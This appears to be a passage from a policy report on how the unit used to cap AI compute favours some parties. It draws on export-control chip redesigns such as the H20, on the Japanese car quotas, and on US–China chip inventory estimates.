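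This is a serious weakness, because some companies have few customers for good reasons. A laboratory that delays a model for more safety tests loses sales, and under the 70% rule it would lose research capacity too. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that policies should avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious laboratories and countries, and fixed customer shares seem to violate that principle. IFP itself prefers incentives that would give companies reason to move resources into wider use of existing models or into safety if automated AI research passed a danger threshold. A laboratory without customers could then choose safety.

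A rule that sets shares of compute also needs a unit for measuring them. Suppose chips reach 40% of their peak speed in research but only 10% when serving customers, because memory limits their speed. If the rule counted operations, a company would have to spend about 90% of its chip time on customers to give them a 70% share. If the rule counted chips, a company with a mixed fleet could serve customers on its older chips and keep newer ones for itself. For example, a company with 100,000 H100s and 100,000 B300s could keep 10,000 B300s for its own use, which would be 5% of its chips but about 7% of its 8-bit speed.

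Lifland and colleagues offer a limit based on time instead of shares of compute. Companies could automate AI research only with models that finished training at least a set number of months earlier, perhaps nine. A laboratory that completes a stronger model every three months would have to use a model three generations old, while a laboratory that completes one a year would never be more than one generation behind. The burden would fall on the fastest developers, regardless of how many customers they had.

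These rules would apply only to American companies, so they would also affect the balance with China. According to ChinaTalk, the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. If the American laboratories could use only 5% of theirs freely, that would equal about 80% of the Chinese laboratories' entire compute, some of which also serves customers. ChinaTalk expects restrictions on compute to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because each further gain in capability requires multiplying the compute used, and Chinese laboratories would have weaker American models to learn from. Lifland and colleagues make the same point about distillation and theft. The 25% share, however, would also give Chinese laboratories some help, because they could read and use whatever American companies had to publish.

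## How buyers and chip makers adapt to the unit

A company that must reserve most of its chips for customers can reserve its oldest ones. Owners and buyers adjust to other limits in much the same way, using less of what the unit measures and more of what it leaves out. These adjustments can make the burden much smaller than it would be if nobody changed their hardware, or shift it to someone else.

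Suppose party A again holds 100,000 chips of 16,000 TPP and party B holds 200,000 chips of 6,000 TPP, under an equal ceiling of 150,000 chips. If nobody will sell B the stronger chip, B loses a quarter of its processing performance. If B can buy that chip, it can replace 80,000 of its weaker chips with 30,000 stronger ones and keep its full 1.2 billion TPP. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, complying would then cost B $900 million.

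### Why a limit on items favours better items

When a limit binds, permission to hold one more item has value, even if nobody trades permits. Economists treat this value as a permit price that buyers pay on top of the item's cost. The permit price is the same for every item, so it raises the cost of an expensive item by a smaller percentage.

Let the strong chip cost $30,000 and the weak one $9,000. Without a limit, a buyer who only wants TPP chooses the weak chip, which is cheaper per unit of performance. A high enough permit price reverses that choice:

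| Charge | Strong chip, cost per 1,000 TPP | Weak chip, cost per 1,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,875 | $1,500 |
| Permit of $3,600 per chip | $2,100 | $2,100 |
| Permit of $10,000 per chip | $2,500 | $3,167 |
| Tariff of 25% | $2,344 | $1,875 |
| Permit of $500 per 1,000 TPP | $2,375 | $2,000 |

With costs c₁ and c₂ and performance q₁ and q₂, the buyer switches to the strong chip when the permit price per chip exceeds

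(c₁q₂ − c₂q₁) ÷ (q₁ − q₂)

which is $3,600 here. A percentage tariff never causes the switch, because it raises both costs in proportion. A permit charged per unit of TPP doesn't cause it either, although it gives the buyer a reason to look for chips with more of something else, such as memory.

Makers can also improve the product itself. *Voluntary Export Restraint in U.S. Autos, 1980-81* (Feenstra, 1984) reviews earlier models of both responses. In these models, a limit on the number of imports raises their quality, but a percentage tariff does not. Trade economists call this effect quality upgrading.

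### The limits on Japanese car exports

In May 1981, under pressure from Congress, Japan agreed to limit the number of cars it exported to the United States, but not their value. The limit for the first year was 1,832,500, including utility vehicles and cars for Puerto Rico, and imports came within a thousand of it. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) gave each producer a fixed share of the limit.

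Feenstra collected prices and features for 22 Japanese models from 1980 to 1982. He used hedonic regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each feature, such as weight, horsepower or air conditioning, adds to a car's price. His measure of a car's quality is the price that its features predict. To separate the effect of the limit from general inflation, he compared Japanese cars with small American ones:

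| Change from 1980 to 1981 | Average price | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese imports | +19.8% | +6.0% |
| Small American cars | +11.4% | +0.7% |
| Difference | 8.4 points | 5.3 points |

Feenstra attributes the extra 8.4-point increase to the limit and concludes that about two-thirds of it paid for better cars. The result depends on the comparison group. The quality of large American cars rose by 4.7% without any limit, partly because buyers moved to the largest models. Japanese imports gained only 1.3 points more in quality and 3.0 points more in price than those cars.

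Japanese trucks make a better comparison because they came from the same country and faced a tariff instead of a quota. The American tariff on compact trucks rose from 4% to 25% in August 1980. Feenstra (1988), in *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos*, found substantial upgrading in cars from 1979 to 1985 but no clear change in the quality of trucks, as the theory predicts.

He also used the trucks to estimate the permit price. Feenstra (1993), in *Measuring the Welfare Effect of Quality Change*, gives these estimates beside a revised quality index:

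| | 1980 | 1981 | 1982 | 1983 | 1984 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in quality during the year | 1.3% | 7.4% | 5.0% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Estimated permit price per car | – | $434 | $707 | $1,085 | $1,096 | $256 |

A permit price of $1,096 adds 22% to the cost of a $5,000 car but only 9% to the cost of a $12,000 car. Over the five years to 1985, prices rose by 49% and quality by about 26%, so better features account for roughly half of the increase. The limit probably did not cause all of this upgrading. Quality kept rising in 1985, when the estimated permit price was statistically indistinguishable from zero, though some of those improvements may have come from designs that producers had begun earlier.

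Japanese producers gained from the limit because MITI gave them their export shares for free and they kept the extra revenue from higher prices. Producers with expensive models were in the best position. Sales of the Toyota Cressida and Datsun 810 Maxima, two of the three most expensive models, grew in 1981 much faster than those of almost every other model, and the Toyota Supra's sales roughly doubled in 1982. The Cressida had become heavier and more powerful, and the Maxima now came with air conditioning and an automatic transmission. After adjusting for such changes, Feenstra finds that the prices of these luxury models had fallen.

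Buyers of ordinary cars paid more and got features they valued at less than their cost. According to Feenstra, the average car in 1985 had $1,608 worth of upgrades compared with 1980, and the loss from upgrading was about $501 per car. This loss was in addition to what buyers paid toward Japanese producers' higher profits.

Limits on steel imports had a similar effect to the car limits. An agreement limited American steel imports by tonnage from 1969 to 1974, and Boorstein and Feenstra found in *Quality Upgrading and Its Welfare Cost in U.S. Steel Imports 1969-74* that the quality of those imports rose 7.4% over the period. Buyers and chip makers could respond to a simple chip quota in the same way, and could have done so under the proposal for 75,000 chips per Chinese buyer.

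### Chips designed to fit the American limits

The first American limits on AI chips set thresholds for each chip. Makers respond to a threshold by reducing only the measured property, and only enough to fall below the limit. A quota on the number of chips instead rewards them for putting more performance into each one.

| Limit | Chip for China | What Nvidia reduced | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
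| October 2022: connections of 600 GB/s, combined with a performance limit | A800 | Connections, from 600 to 400 GB/s | The A100's arithmetic speed |
| The same | H800 | Connections, by about half | The H100's AI arithmetic speed |
| October 2023: TPP and performance density | H20 | TPP, from 15,832 to 2,368 | Connections of 900 GB/s, with more memory bandwidth than the H100 |
| April 2025: the H20's own memory or connection bandwidth | None that avoided the limit | – | – |

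#### The 2022 limit: the A800 and H800

The October 2022 rule covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). A chip also had to reach a performance limit of 4,800, so a maker could escape the rule by reducing either property. Nvidia lowered the data rate to 400 gigabytes per second in the A800, which it began selling in November 2022, as Data Center Dynamics reported.

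The A800 was otherwise essentially the same as the A100, according to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*. Nvidia's datasheet for a workstation version of the A800 lists 623.8 teraFLOPS. This is twice the A100's dense 16-bit rate, so it is presumably a sparse figure for the same speed. At that speed, the chip's TPP is about 4,990. Nvidia could have got below 4,800 by slowing the A100 by only 4%, but it would have had to slow the H100 by about 70%.

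Nvidia declined to disclose exactly how the H800 differed from the H100. Press reports put its connections at about 300 gigabytes per second, half the rate of the H100's plug-in card. A server guide from Lenovo Press lists only two differences, the speed of the connections and of 64-bit arithmetic, which AI models rarely need.

Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all used the H800. A company whose job fitted on one H800 lost almost nothing compared with an H100 owner. Companies doing large training runs lost more, because those runs constantly move data between chips. They lost less if their engineers could reduce that traffic.

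#### The 2023 limits: the H20

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped connection speed as a criterion and kept the performance limit (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). This brought the A800 and H800 under export controls. BIS also limited performance density to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips into an equally powerful system.

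The rule in the Federal Register requires a licence for a data-centre chip with at least 4,800 TPP, or with at least 1,600 TPP and a density of at least 5.92. Below these levels, a second tier requires exporters to notify the government before shipping to China. This tier covers chips with at least 2,400 TPP and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with at least 1,600 TPP and a density of at least 3.2.

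Nvidia designed the H20 to avoid both tiers. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 below the 2,400 threshold, a gap small enough for statistical tests for clustering to detect. At that TPP, a density below 3.2 requires at least 740 square millimetres of silicon, so only a maker able to use a large chip for a modest amount of computation could do the same. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia had samples ready within about three weeks of the new rule.

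With the H20, Nvidia reversed the trade-off it had made in the A800. It cut the chip's arithmetic speed but restored the full connection speed, which no longer counted toward the limit, and gave it faster memory than the H100's. Patel and colleagues put the H20 more than 20% ahead of the H100 at running language models, an advantage that would apply mainly when memory is the bottleneck.

The gap therefore favoured companies that served models over those that trained them. According to heise online's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules* (2025), Chinese companies at first rejected Nvidia's export chips but reportedly ordered more H20s in early 2025 to run DeepSeek's models. They may also have ordered more because they expected a ban. If so, buyers were adapting by changing when they bought chips as well as which chips they bought.

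AMD designed a cut-down chip, the MI309, for China, but it was still too powerful to get an American export licence, according to TechPowerUp.

#### Memory bandwidth from 2025

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's filing (2025), the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, connection bandwidth or a combination of the two. Fortune (2025) reported that it also applied to AMD's MI308. Another redesign with low TPP and fast memory would no longer have avoided the licence requirement.

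For the quarter that ended that month, Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion and a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. A maker that designs a chip around one unit can lose heavily when the regulator adds another. By January 2026, the American rules set numerical limits on both memory bandwidth and TPP.

### Likely adjustments to caps in other units

No country has imposed a lasting cap on total TPP, power or training operations, so there is no record of how parties would respond, but the same reasoning about permit prices suggests what they would do.

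**TPP.** Owners would want more memory for each unit of TPP. A tight cap would therefore make the H200 more attractive than the H100, which has the same TPP but less memory. Demand for memory would then rise, which would favour parties with access to foreign suppliers. According to IFP, China has extremely limited capacity to make high-bandwidth memory, the kind these chips use.

Chip makers could also remove speed that counts toward the limit but that few customers use, such as the extra 4-bit speed that makes a B300 count 1.5 times as much as a B200.

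**Power.** A power cap would lead owners to replace old chips early with more efficient ones. They could also run their chips more slowly, since processors usually do more work per watt below full speed. If a chip keeps 85% of its speed at 70% of its power, a site under a fixed cap could run 43% more chips and do 21% more computation. This favours owners who can afford the extra chips.

If a cap or quota were measured in memory bandwidth, a provider could adapt by serving more users at once, so that each time the chip read the model from memory, it would produce part of many answers. Large providers with steady demand could do this easily. A hospital that runs its own model for a few doctors would rarely have enough requests to combine.

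**Operations.** Under a cap on operations per run, extra chips let a developer finish training sooner but not do more of it. The developer could therefore train on fewer chips for longer and use the rest to serve customers. Developers with many chips and many customers would lose less than those that bought chips only for training.

A hardware cap would also lead to longer runs, but for a different reason. In the earlier example, 3,000 H100s performed 10^25 operations in about 98 days. A developer capped at 900 would need about 325 days. To finish on the same date, it would have to start more than seven months earlier, with older methods. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, as estimated, the older methods would be about half as efficient. The developer would therefore lose about half of its effective compute, rather than the 70% it would lose by keeping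 to a 98-day run.

There is a point at which running longer stops helping. For a fixed cluster and finish date, a run of length L years that starts with the methods then available produces effective compute in proportion to

L × 3^(−L)

This is highest when the run length L is 1 ÷ ln 3 years, or about 11 months. A developer whose runs already last that long could not reduce the effect of a hardware cap by extending them.

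### Who can adapt and who cannot

Chip designers have the most options, because they can change what a chip does before anyone buys it. But a special version has to sell in large numbers to repay the cost of designing and testing it. China was a big enough market for Nvidia to create several such chips. A small country under a tight cap in an unusual unit would probably have to choose from chips designed for other buyers.

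Large buyers can partly offset a limit by hiring engineers to reduce traffic between chips, ordering early or commissioning their own designs. IFP points out that where buyers can network chips in similar ways, performance per dollar matters more than the performance of a single chip. A buyer with enough money and space can therefore make up for weaker chips by using more of them, as long as the limit is not on the number of chips.

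A university with two servers has few of these choices. It cannot easily replace half its hardware or sell spare capacity, and its research budget may not cover a newer model even if that model uses less of the allowance. Even a large company is constrained if it depends on a weaker supplier. IFP reported in December 2025 that Huawei did not plan to produce a chip matching the H200 until late 2027 at the earliest. A Chinese company restricted to Huawei's chips could not respond to a chip quota by upgrading to that level, while an American competitor could do so immediately.

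Regulators often try to limit adjustment by giving little notice. In the Federal Register, BIS defended the quick start of its 2022 controls by arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese companies time to stockpile equipment and components. Short notice reduces stockpiling, but it also gives small buyers less time to adjust, while companies with cash, spare storage and lobbyists in Washington may have ordered before the rule appears.

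### When adaptation serves the limit's purpose

A regulator may want parties to adapt. If the 2022 rule was meant to hinder large training runs while allowing ordinary computing, slower connections were a reasonable outcome. TechPowerUp (2023) expected the H800's slower connections to slow the training of large models. Nvidia presented the A800 as compliant, telling AI Business that customers could not reprogram it to exceed the government's limit.

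BIS, however, concluded in its 2023 rule that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered nearly comparable capability for training AI models. If so, chip makers had removed too little of what the government wanted to restrict. The H20 is a stronger case for adaptation because it had so little arithmetic performance for training. But it was very good at running models, so whether it defeated the later limits depends on whether they were also meant to restrict that use.

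The car limits were meant to protect American jobs. Feenstra estimates that they saved 5,600 to 11,100 jobs in the first year, under the demand assumptions he considers most plausible. More than 200,000 workers were on indefinite layoff at the time. Upgrading reduced the effect because buyers got a better car for each unit of the quota. But some trade economists argue that, for the same reason, a quota wastes less than a tariff that admits the same number of cars.

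If owners respond to a power cap by switching to more efficient chips, the cap still protects the electricity grid but fails to restrain AI capabilities. Owners who can afford new chips also keep more of their computing power under the cap than owners who cannot.

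## Testing whether a unit favours a party

Owners who can replace their chips may avoid most of a limit's burden, so a test of a unit has to cover the hardware parties would buy as well as what they hold now. The analyst first has to decide what would count as fair. The calculations then need little more than a list of chips and some multiplication.

### Standards of fairness

Under equal proportional sacrifice, every party gives up the same percentage of its computing power. Preserving the present balance means keeping the ratio between the parties as it is. Equal remaining capability means all parties end up with the same amount. The table applies these standards to parties A and B from the earlier examples, which hold 1.6 and 1.2 billion TPP. For the freeze, it assumes that over two years A would otherwise have doubled its TPP and B tripled its own.

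| Limit | Equal proportional sacrifice | Present balance | Equal remaining capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 1 billion TPP each | Fails: A loses 37.5%, B 17% | Fails: 4 to 3 becomes 1 to 1 | Passes |
| 20% cut in TPP | Passes | Passes | Fails: 1.28 against 0.96 billion |
| Two-year freeze on TPP | Fails: A forgoes 50%, B 67% | Passes | Fails: 1.6 against 1.2 billion |

Every row uses TPP as the unit, yet each limit passes at least one standard and fails another. If A and B each gave up half of what they would have had in two years, rather than freezing their holdings, A would have 1.6 billion TPP and B 1.8 billion. A party that is ahead will therefore prefer to preserve the present balance, while one that is catching up will prefer equal sacrifice. Calculation cannot settle which standard is right, but an analyst who chooses one before running the numbers cannot choose it to suit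 the result.

The test also needs a yardstick, meaning a measure of capability separate from the counting unit. Otherwise it is circular, because a 20% cut in chips always removes 20% of each party's chips. The choice of yardstick can decide the result. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's new Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. Under a spending cap of $1 billion, a party buying only the Huawei chip could own 50,000, and a party buying only the Nvidia chip could own 25,000. Both would have the same total memory bandwidth, 200,000 terabytes per second, but the Nvidia buyer would have 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic speed. Bandwidth is the better yardstick if the limit is meant to restrain the use of models, and arithmetic speed is better if it is meant to restrain training.

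### The procedure

1. List how many chips of each type every party holds.

2. For each unit under consideration, multiply the number of chips of each type (n) by the units that one such chip counts for (w), and add up the results:

 holding H = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

3. Calculate each party's share:

 share = H ÷ sum of all parties' holdings

4. Use the allocation rule to find each party's limit L. The limit binds a party if H is greater than L. Work out which chips that party would give up, and measure its capability C with the yardstick before and after:

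 burden = 1 − (C after ÷ C before)

 If all of a party's chips are identical, this equals 1 − (L ÷ H).

5. Compare the burdens across units, and note every case where a change of unit changes which party the limit binds or which one loses more.

6. Repeat the calculation with projected holdings, with the chips that parties would buy under the rule, and with the low and high ends of any uncertain figure.

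Limits compared across different units should be equally strict. For example, each limit could be set so that the parties together lose the same total capability. Otherwise the difference between a loose chip cap and a tight power cap could be mistaken for an effect of the unit.

Epoch AI, ChinaTalk and the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) have published estimates of what the United States and China each make or hold. These estimates provide the inputs for such a test, but they do not test a cap in several units. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a qualitative model of competition between states, expresses a country's AI power in zettaFLOPS (10^21 operations per second) and does not test a cap either.

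### Huawei and Nvidia in 2025

Huawei and Nvidia are the largest makers of AI chips in China and the United States respectively, so their output can stand in for national production. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for CFR, assumes that Nvidia made 4.5 million AI chips in 2025, and cites reports that 80% were from its Blackwell generation and 20% from the older Hopper generation. Its high scenario for Huawei is 800,000 Ascend 910Cs.

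McGuire calls this scenario aggressive. The US Commerce Department had predicted 200,000 chips for China, and other public estimates reached 400,000. But Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is also 800,000 Ascend chips, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates 805,000. The table therefore uses 800,000 as the main case and 200,000 as the low case.

| Unit | Nvidia | Huawei | Huawei as % of Nvidia | With 200,000 Huawei chips |
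|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 4.5 million | 0.8 million | 18% | 4% |
| 8-bit speed (H100-equivalents) | 9.1 million | 0.61 million | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| TPP | 144–209 billion | 9.6 billion | 4.6–6.7% | 1.2–1.7% |
| Server power | 8.0 gigawatts | 1.3–1.5 gigawatts | 16–19% | 4–5% |

The range for TPP reflects uncertainty about Nvidia's product mix. The lower total assumes that every Blackwell chip was a B200, and the higher total assumes that every one was a B300, whose TPP is 50% higher. McGuire finds that 800,000 Huawei chips would equal about 5% of Nvidia's aggregate computing power, which is within the calculated range.

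These rows still make Huawei look somewhat stronger than it is. According to SemiAnalysis, only 653,000 of Huawei's chips were 910Cs. If the rest were the weaker 910Bs, Huawei's 8-bit speed falls to about 6% of Nvidia's. The 910C also has no circuits for 8-bit floating-point numbers, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's. A rule that counted the 910C's 16-bit operations but the H100's 8-bit ones would cut Huawei's figure in half. McGuire also cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, compared with the 76% its specifications imply.

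The power figures are the least reliable. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's projection for the site in early 2028 implies 2.5 kilowatts, and the table applies both rates to Huawei's output. Epoch AI bases its estimates partly on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and the efficiency of the chips, so the power and computing figures are not fully independent. For Nvidia, the table uses server ratings of about 1.3 kilowatts per Hopper chip and 1.9 per Blackwell chip.

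Nvidia's output is larger than Huawei's in every row, so an equal ceiling on annual output would bind the American side first, whatever the unit. The unit would determine how much China could still expand production. If the ceiling were half of Nvidia's output, Huawei could increase production 2.8-fold under a chip count, roughly threefold under a power limit, and 7.5-fold under a limit on 8-bit speed.

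Including other makers changes the numbers only slightly. McGuire estimates that Google made around 3 million chips in 2025, with a combined computing power equal to 34% of Nvidia's total. He calculates that 300,000 chips from China's Cambricon would add 12% to Huawei's total in the high scenario. With both included, China's output is 15% of America's by chip count and 5.6% by 8-bit speed.

### Projected growth

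McGuire's high scenario runs to 2027. By chip count, Huawei would be catching up with Nvidia, but by computing power it would be falling further behind:

| Year | Huawei chips | Nvidia chips | Huawei as % of Nvidia, by chips | By computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.8 million | 4.5 million | 18% | about 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | 30% | 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 10.1 million | 40% | 2% |

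The trends differ because Nvidia's chips are improving quickly, while Huawei's Ascend 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 follow the same pattern. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s.

Suppose, then, that an agreement preserved the 2025 ratio between the two companies' output, so that whichever grew faster in the chosen unit would have to hold back. With SemiAnalysis' chip mix for 2025 and Epoch AI's forecast for 2026, the unit decides which company that is:

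| Unit | Huawei as % of Nvidia, 2025 | 2026 | Company that must hold back | Output it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 18% | 25% | Huawei | 30% |
| 8-bit speed | 6% | 4% | Nvidia | 37% |

At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's 2026 share by computing power would reach 6%. The ratio would then be almost unchanged from 2025, and a limit on 8-bit speed would bind neither company. Under the same forecast for Nvidia, a limit on chip count would still restrict Huawei unless it made fewer than about 1.05 million chips.

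The base year matters too. Huawei's 2026 output depends on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out that year. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's computing output would be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. A ratio fixed at the 2026 level of almost 4% would allow Nvidia only about a quarter of its forecast output in 2028, while a ratio fixed in 2028 would hold Huawei to about 1%, its weakest position.

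The gap is smaller when measured by memory bandwidth. Epoch AI expects the total bandwidth of Huawei's output, using only Chinese-made memory, to rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. China would therefore count for about three times as much in this unit as in 8-bit speed. It would have less room under an equal ceiling, but would look less far behind in a negotiation over ratios.

### Chips already in place

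A cap on holdings requires an inventory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* provides one for China by adding up purchases, domestic production, smuggling and rentals. The count of smuggled chips comes from a comparison in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

| Source of China's chips | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 1.97 million | 0.46 million |
| Domestic production | 2.45 million | 0.90 million |
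| Smuggling | 0.38 million | 0.45 million |
| Total in China | 4.8 million | 1.8 million |
| Rented abroad | no count | 1.03 million |

H20s account for almost 1.5 million of the legal imports. They make up 31% of the chips in China but only 12% of those chips' combined 8-bit speed.

For comparison, Nvidia said it had sold 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, according to Epoch AI. These 7 million chips equal about 10.8 million H100s. They are an imperfect stand-in for the United States because they include sales to Europe and elsewhere and leave out chips such as Google's TPUs. China's chips still show how large the effect of the unit can be, since they come to 68% of this group's total by count and 17% by 8-bit speed.

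Both fleets are mixed, so an equal percentage cut in chips would burden them differently. If owners give up the chips with the least 8-bit speed first, the losses are as follows:

| Cut in number of chips | 8-bit speed lost in China | 8-bit speed lost by Nvidia's customers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 13% |
| 50% | 20% | 32% |

The chip count favours China here, because China has many weak chips to give up.

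This result depends on which measure is used. The 50% cut assumes China gives up all its H20s, but by memory bandwidth those chips equal about 1.8 million H100s, roughly twice the total for all the Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's inventory. A country that mainly needed to serve users would keep its H20s and give up other chips, so it would lose more than 20% of its 8-bit speed.

#### Purchases under the rule

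Under a freeze on the number of chips, either side could replace old chips with better ones. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a think-tank brief, estimates that the American rule of January 2026 would allow sales of about 890,000 H200-class chips to China. If China swapped that many H20s for H200s, its 8-bit speed would rise by about 42%. A freeze on 8-bit speed would prevent this gain.

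Without imports, China could gain much less. Huawei's 950DT has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 in 2026. Replacing H20s with these chips would add 6%, while Nvidia's customers elsewhere could add 47% by replacing all their Hopper chips with B300s. So a freeze on chip numbers would treat the two sides about equally if China could buy H200s, but would favour the American side if it could not.

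IAPS says that the full 890,000 chips would raise China's processing power by over 250% relative to its projected 2026 baseline. This implies a baseline below 360,000 H100-equivalents. If the baseline were instead the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects from Huawei alone, the same exports would raise processing power by only about 100%. Anyone repeating the test with imports should state which baseline they use.

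#### Uncertain inventories

ChinaTalk estimates China's total computing power, including rented chips, at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. If each country could use at most 2.5 million, China would have to give up 11% of its total at the median estimate, nothing at the low end and 48% at the high end. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the computing power that Chinese models need, also came to about 2.8 million, which lends the total some support. Still, ChinaTalk claims confidence only within an order of magnitude and does not subtract chips that have worn out.

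Smuggled chips are an important source of this uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It doesn't know how much smuggling goes undetected, so it allows for a detection rate from 10% to 80%. A mismatch in trade records is another clue. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

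The unit also affects how far the estimates disagree. Epoch AI's figure for smuggling is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's in H100-equivalents but only 23% higher in chips, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were Blackwells. A chip count is less sensitive to mistakes about which models the smugglers carried.

Official totals can be just as hard to use when they don't specify the precision of the operations counted. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, or 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit operations.

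The analyst must also decide which chips to count as a party's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. ChinaTalk includes both, and its total is about 14% of the world stock it assumes, 20 million H100-equivalents. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat Epoch AI's data on Chinese computing systems as a lower bound.

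China looks much larger by chip count than by computing power at either end of Epoch AI's range for smuggling. Its chips come to between 66% and 79% of Nvidia's sales elsewhere by count, and between 15% and 27% by 8-bit speed. It is still unclear whether China would exceed a ceiling of 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

### Two developers with different hardware

The same test works for companies. Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, almost 4 million of them in its own TPUs, while the other large American cloud companies have mostly bought Nvidia chips. Suppose one developer has 800,000 TPUs, as many as Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026, and another has 700,000 B300s. Suppose also that the ceiling in each unit is halfway between the two holdings as measured in that unit.

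| Unit | TPU owner | B300 owner | Who is bound | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 800,000 | 700,000 | TPU owner | 6% |
| 8-bit speed (H100-equivalents) | 2.0 million | 1.6 million | TPU owner | 10% |
| TPP (as a number of H100s) | 2.0 million | 2.4 million | B300 owner | 8% |

Here the limit binds a different developer depending on whether it is measured in 8-bit speed or TPP, because the B300 has extra 4-bit speed. The table assumes the TPUs have none.

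An outsider could not easily run this test on real companies. Epoch AI says that most of its 90% ranges for chip sales span a factor of about two, which is far more than the difference between these developers, so the companies would have to declare their own inventories. OpenAI and Anthropic would have little to declare under a limit on ownership, because they get almost all their computing power from cloud providers.

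Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates how much chip capacity five leading developers use, regardless of who owns the chips, but it relies on the developers' statements about power capacity where available. Using these estimates to compare power with H100-equivalents would be partly circular, because Epoch AI calculated one from the other.

### Clustering below a limit

Once a rule is in force, analysts can look for signs that producers designed their products around it. Economists call one such test bunching analysis. The analyst sorts products by the measured property, draws a smooth curve through the numbers well away from the threshold, and uses it to predict how many products should lie close to the threshold. The excess over that prediction is the estimated response:

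excess = observed number near the threshold − predicted number

*The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2018) used this method to study Japanese fuel-economy rules. The rules sorted cars into weight classes and set a lower fuel-economy target for each heavier class. A maker could therefore get an easier target for a car just below a class boundary by adding a little weight. According to E2e's *Working Papers*, a series by energy economists, the study used ten years of data on the Japanese car market, including two changes of regulation.

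In a conference draft of the study, Ito and Sallee found that 10% of vehicles bunched at the weights where the target dropped. Heavier cars impose costs on other people, and Ito and Sallee estimated that the added weight caused a loss of $1,500 per affected car and about $700 million a year across the market. Dividing the total by the loss per car gives about 470,000 affected cars a year.

Japan later offered an incentive for cars that beat their fuel-economy target. A maker could qualify by improving fuel economy, adding weight to get an easier target, or both. Ito and Sallee compared the 2008 version of each model, from before the incentive, with its redesigned 2012 version. This showed how each model's weight and fuel economy had changed, which a count of cars near a threshold could not have shown.

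Chip limits offer fewer products to study. Epoch AI's hardware database has just over 180 accelerators, so sorting them into 20 ranges of TPP would put about nine in each on average. It helps to count units sold rather than products. The H20, which is 32 TPP below a notification threshold of 2,400, makes up about three-quarters of the chips that ChinaTalk lists as legal imports. Sales outside China would be a useful comparison, because they shouldn't cluster just below 2,400 TPP where the threshold doesn't apply.

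AMD's MI325X is just below the American TPP limit of January 2026, but this is not evidence that AMD adapted to the limit, because AMD designed the chip before the limit existed.

The 12 million TPP threshold for remote access may suit bunching analysis better, because it applies to data centres, which are far more numerous than chip models. If many operators provided restricted customers with the equivalent of 700 to 757 H100s and few provided slightly more, those just below the threshold would probably be staying there on purpose. But operators below the threshold do not need this licence, so BIS may have the least information about the data centres where the clustering would appear.

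### Comparing affected and unaffected parties

Bunching analysis misses parties that leave the market or buy less. To find these effects, an analyst can compare parties under the limit with similar parties outside it, before and after the rule:

effect = (change for affected parties) − (change for unaffected parties)

Suppose cloud operators with Chinese customers grew by 60% in the year before a rule and 30% in the year after, while other operators grew by 55% and then 45%. Growth fell by 30 percentage points in the affected group and 10 in the other, so the estimated effect of the rule is a 20-point reduction in growth.

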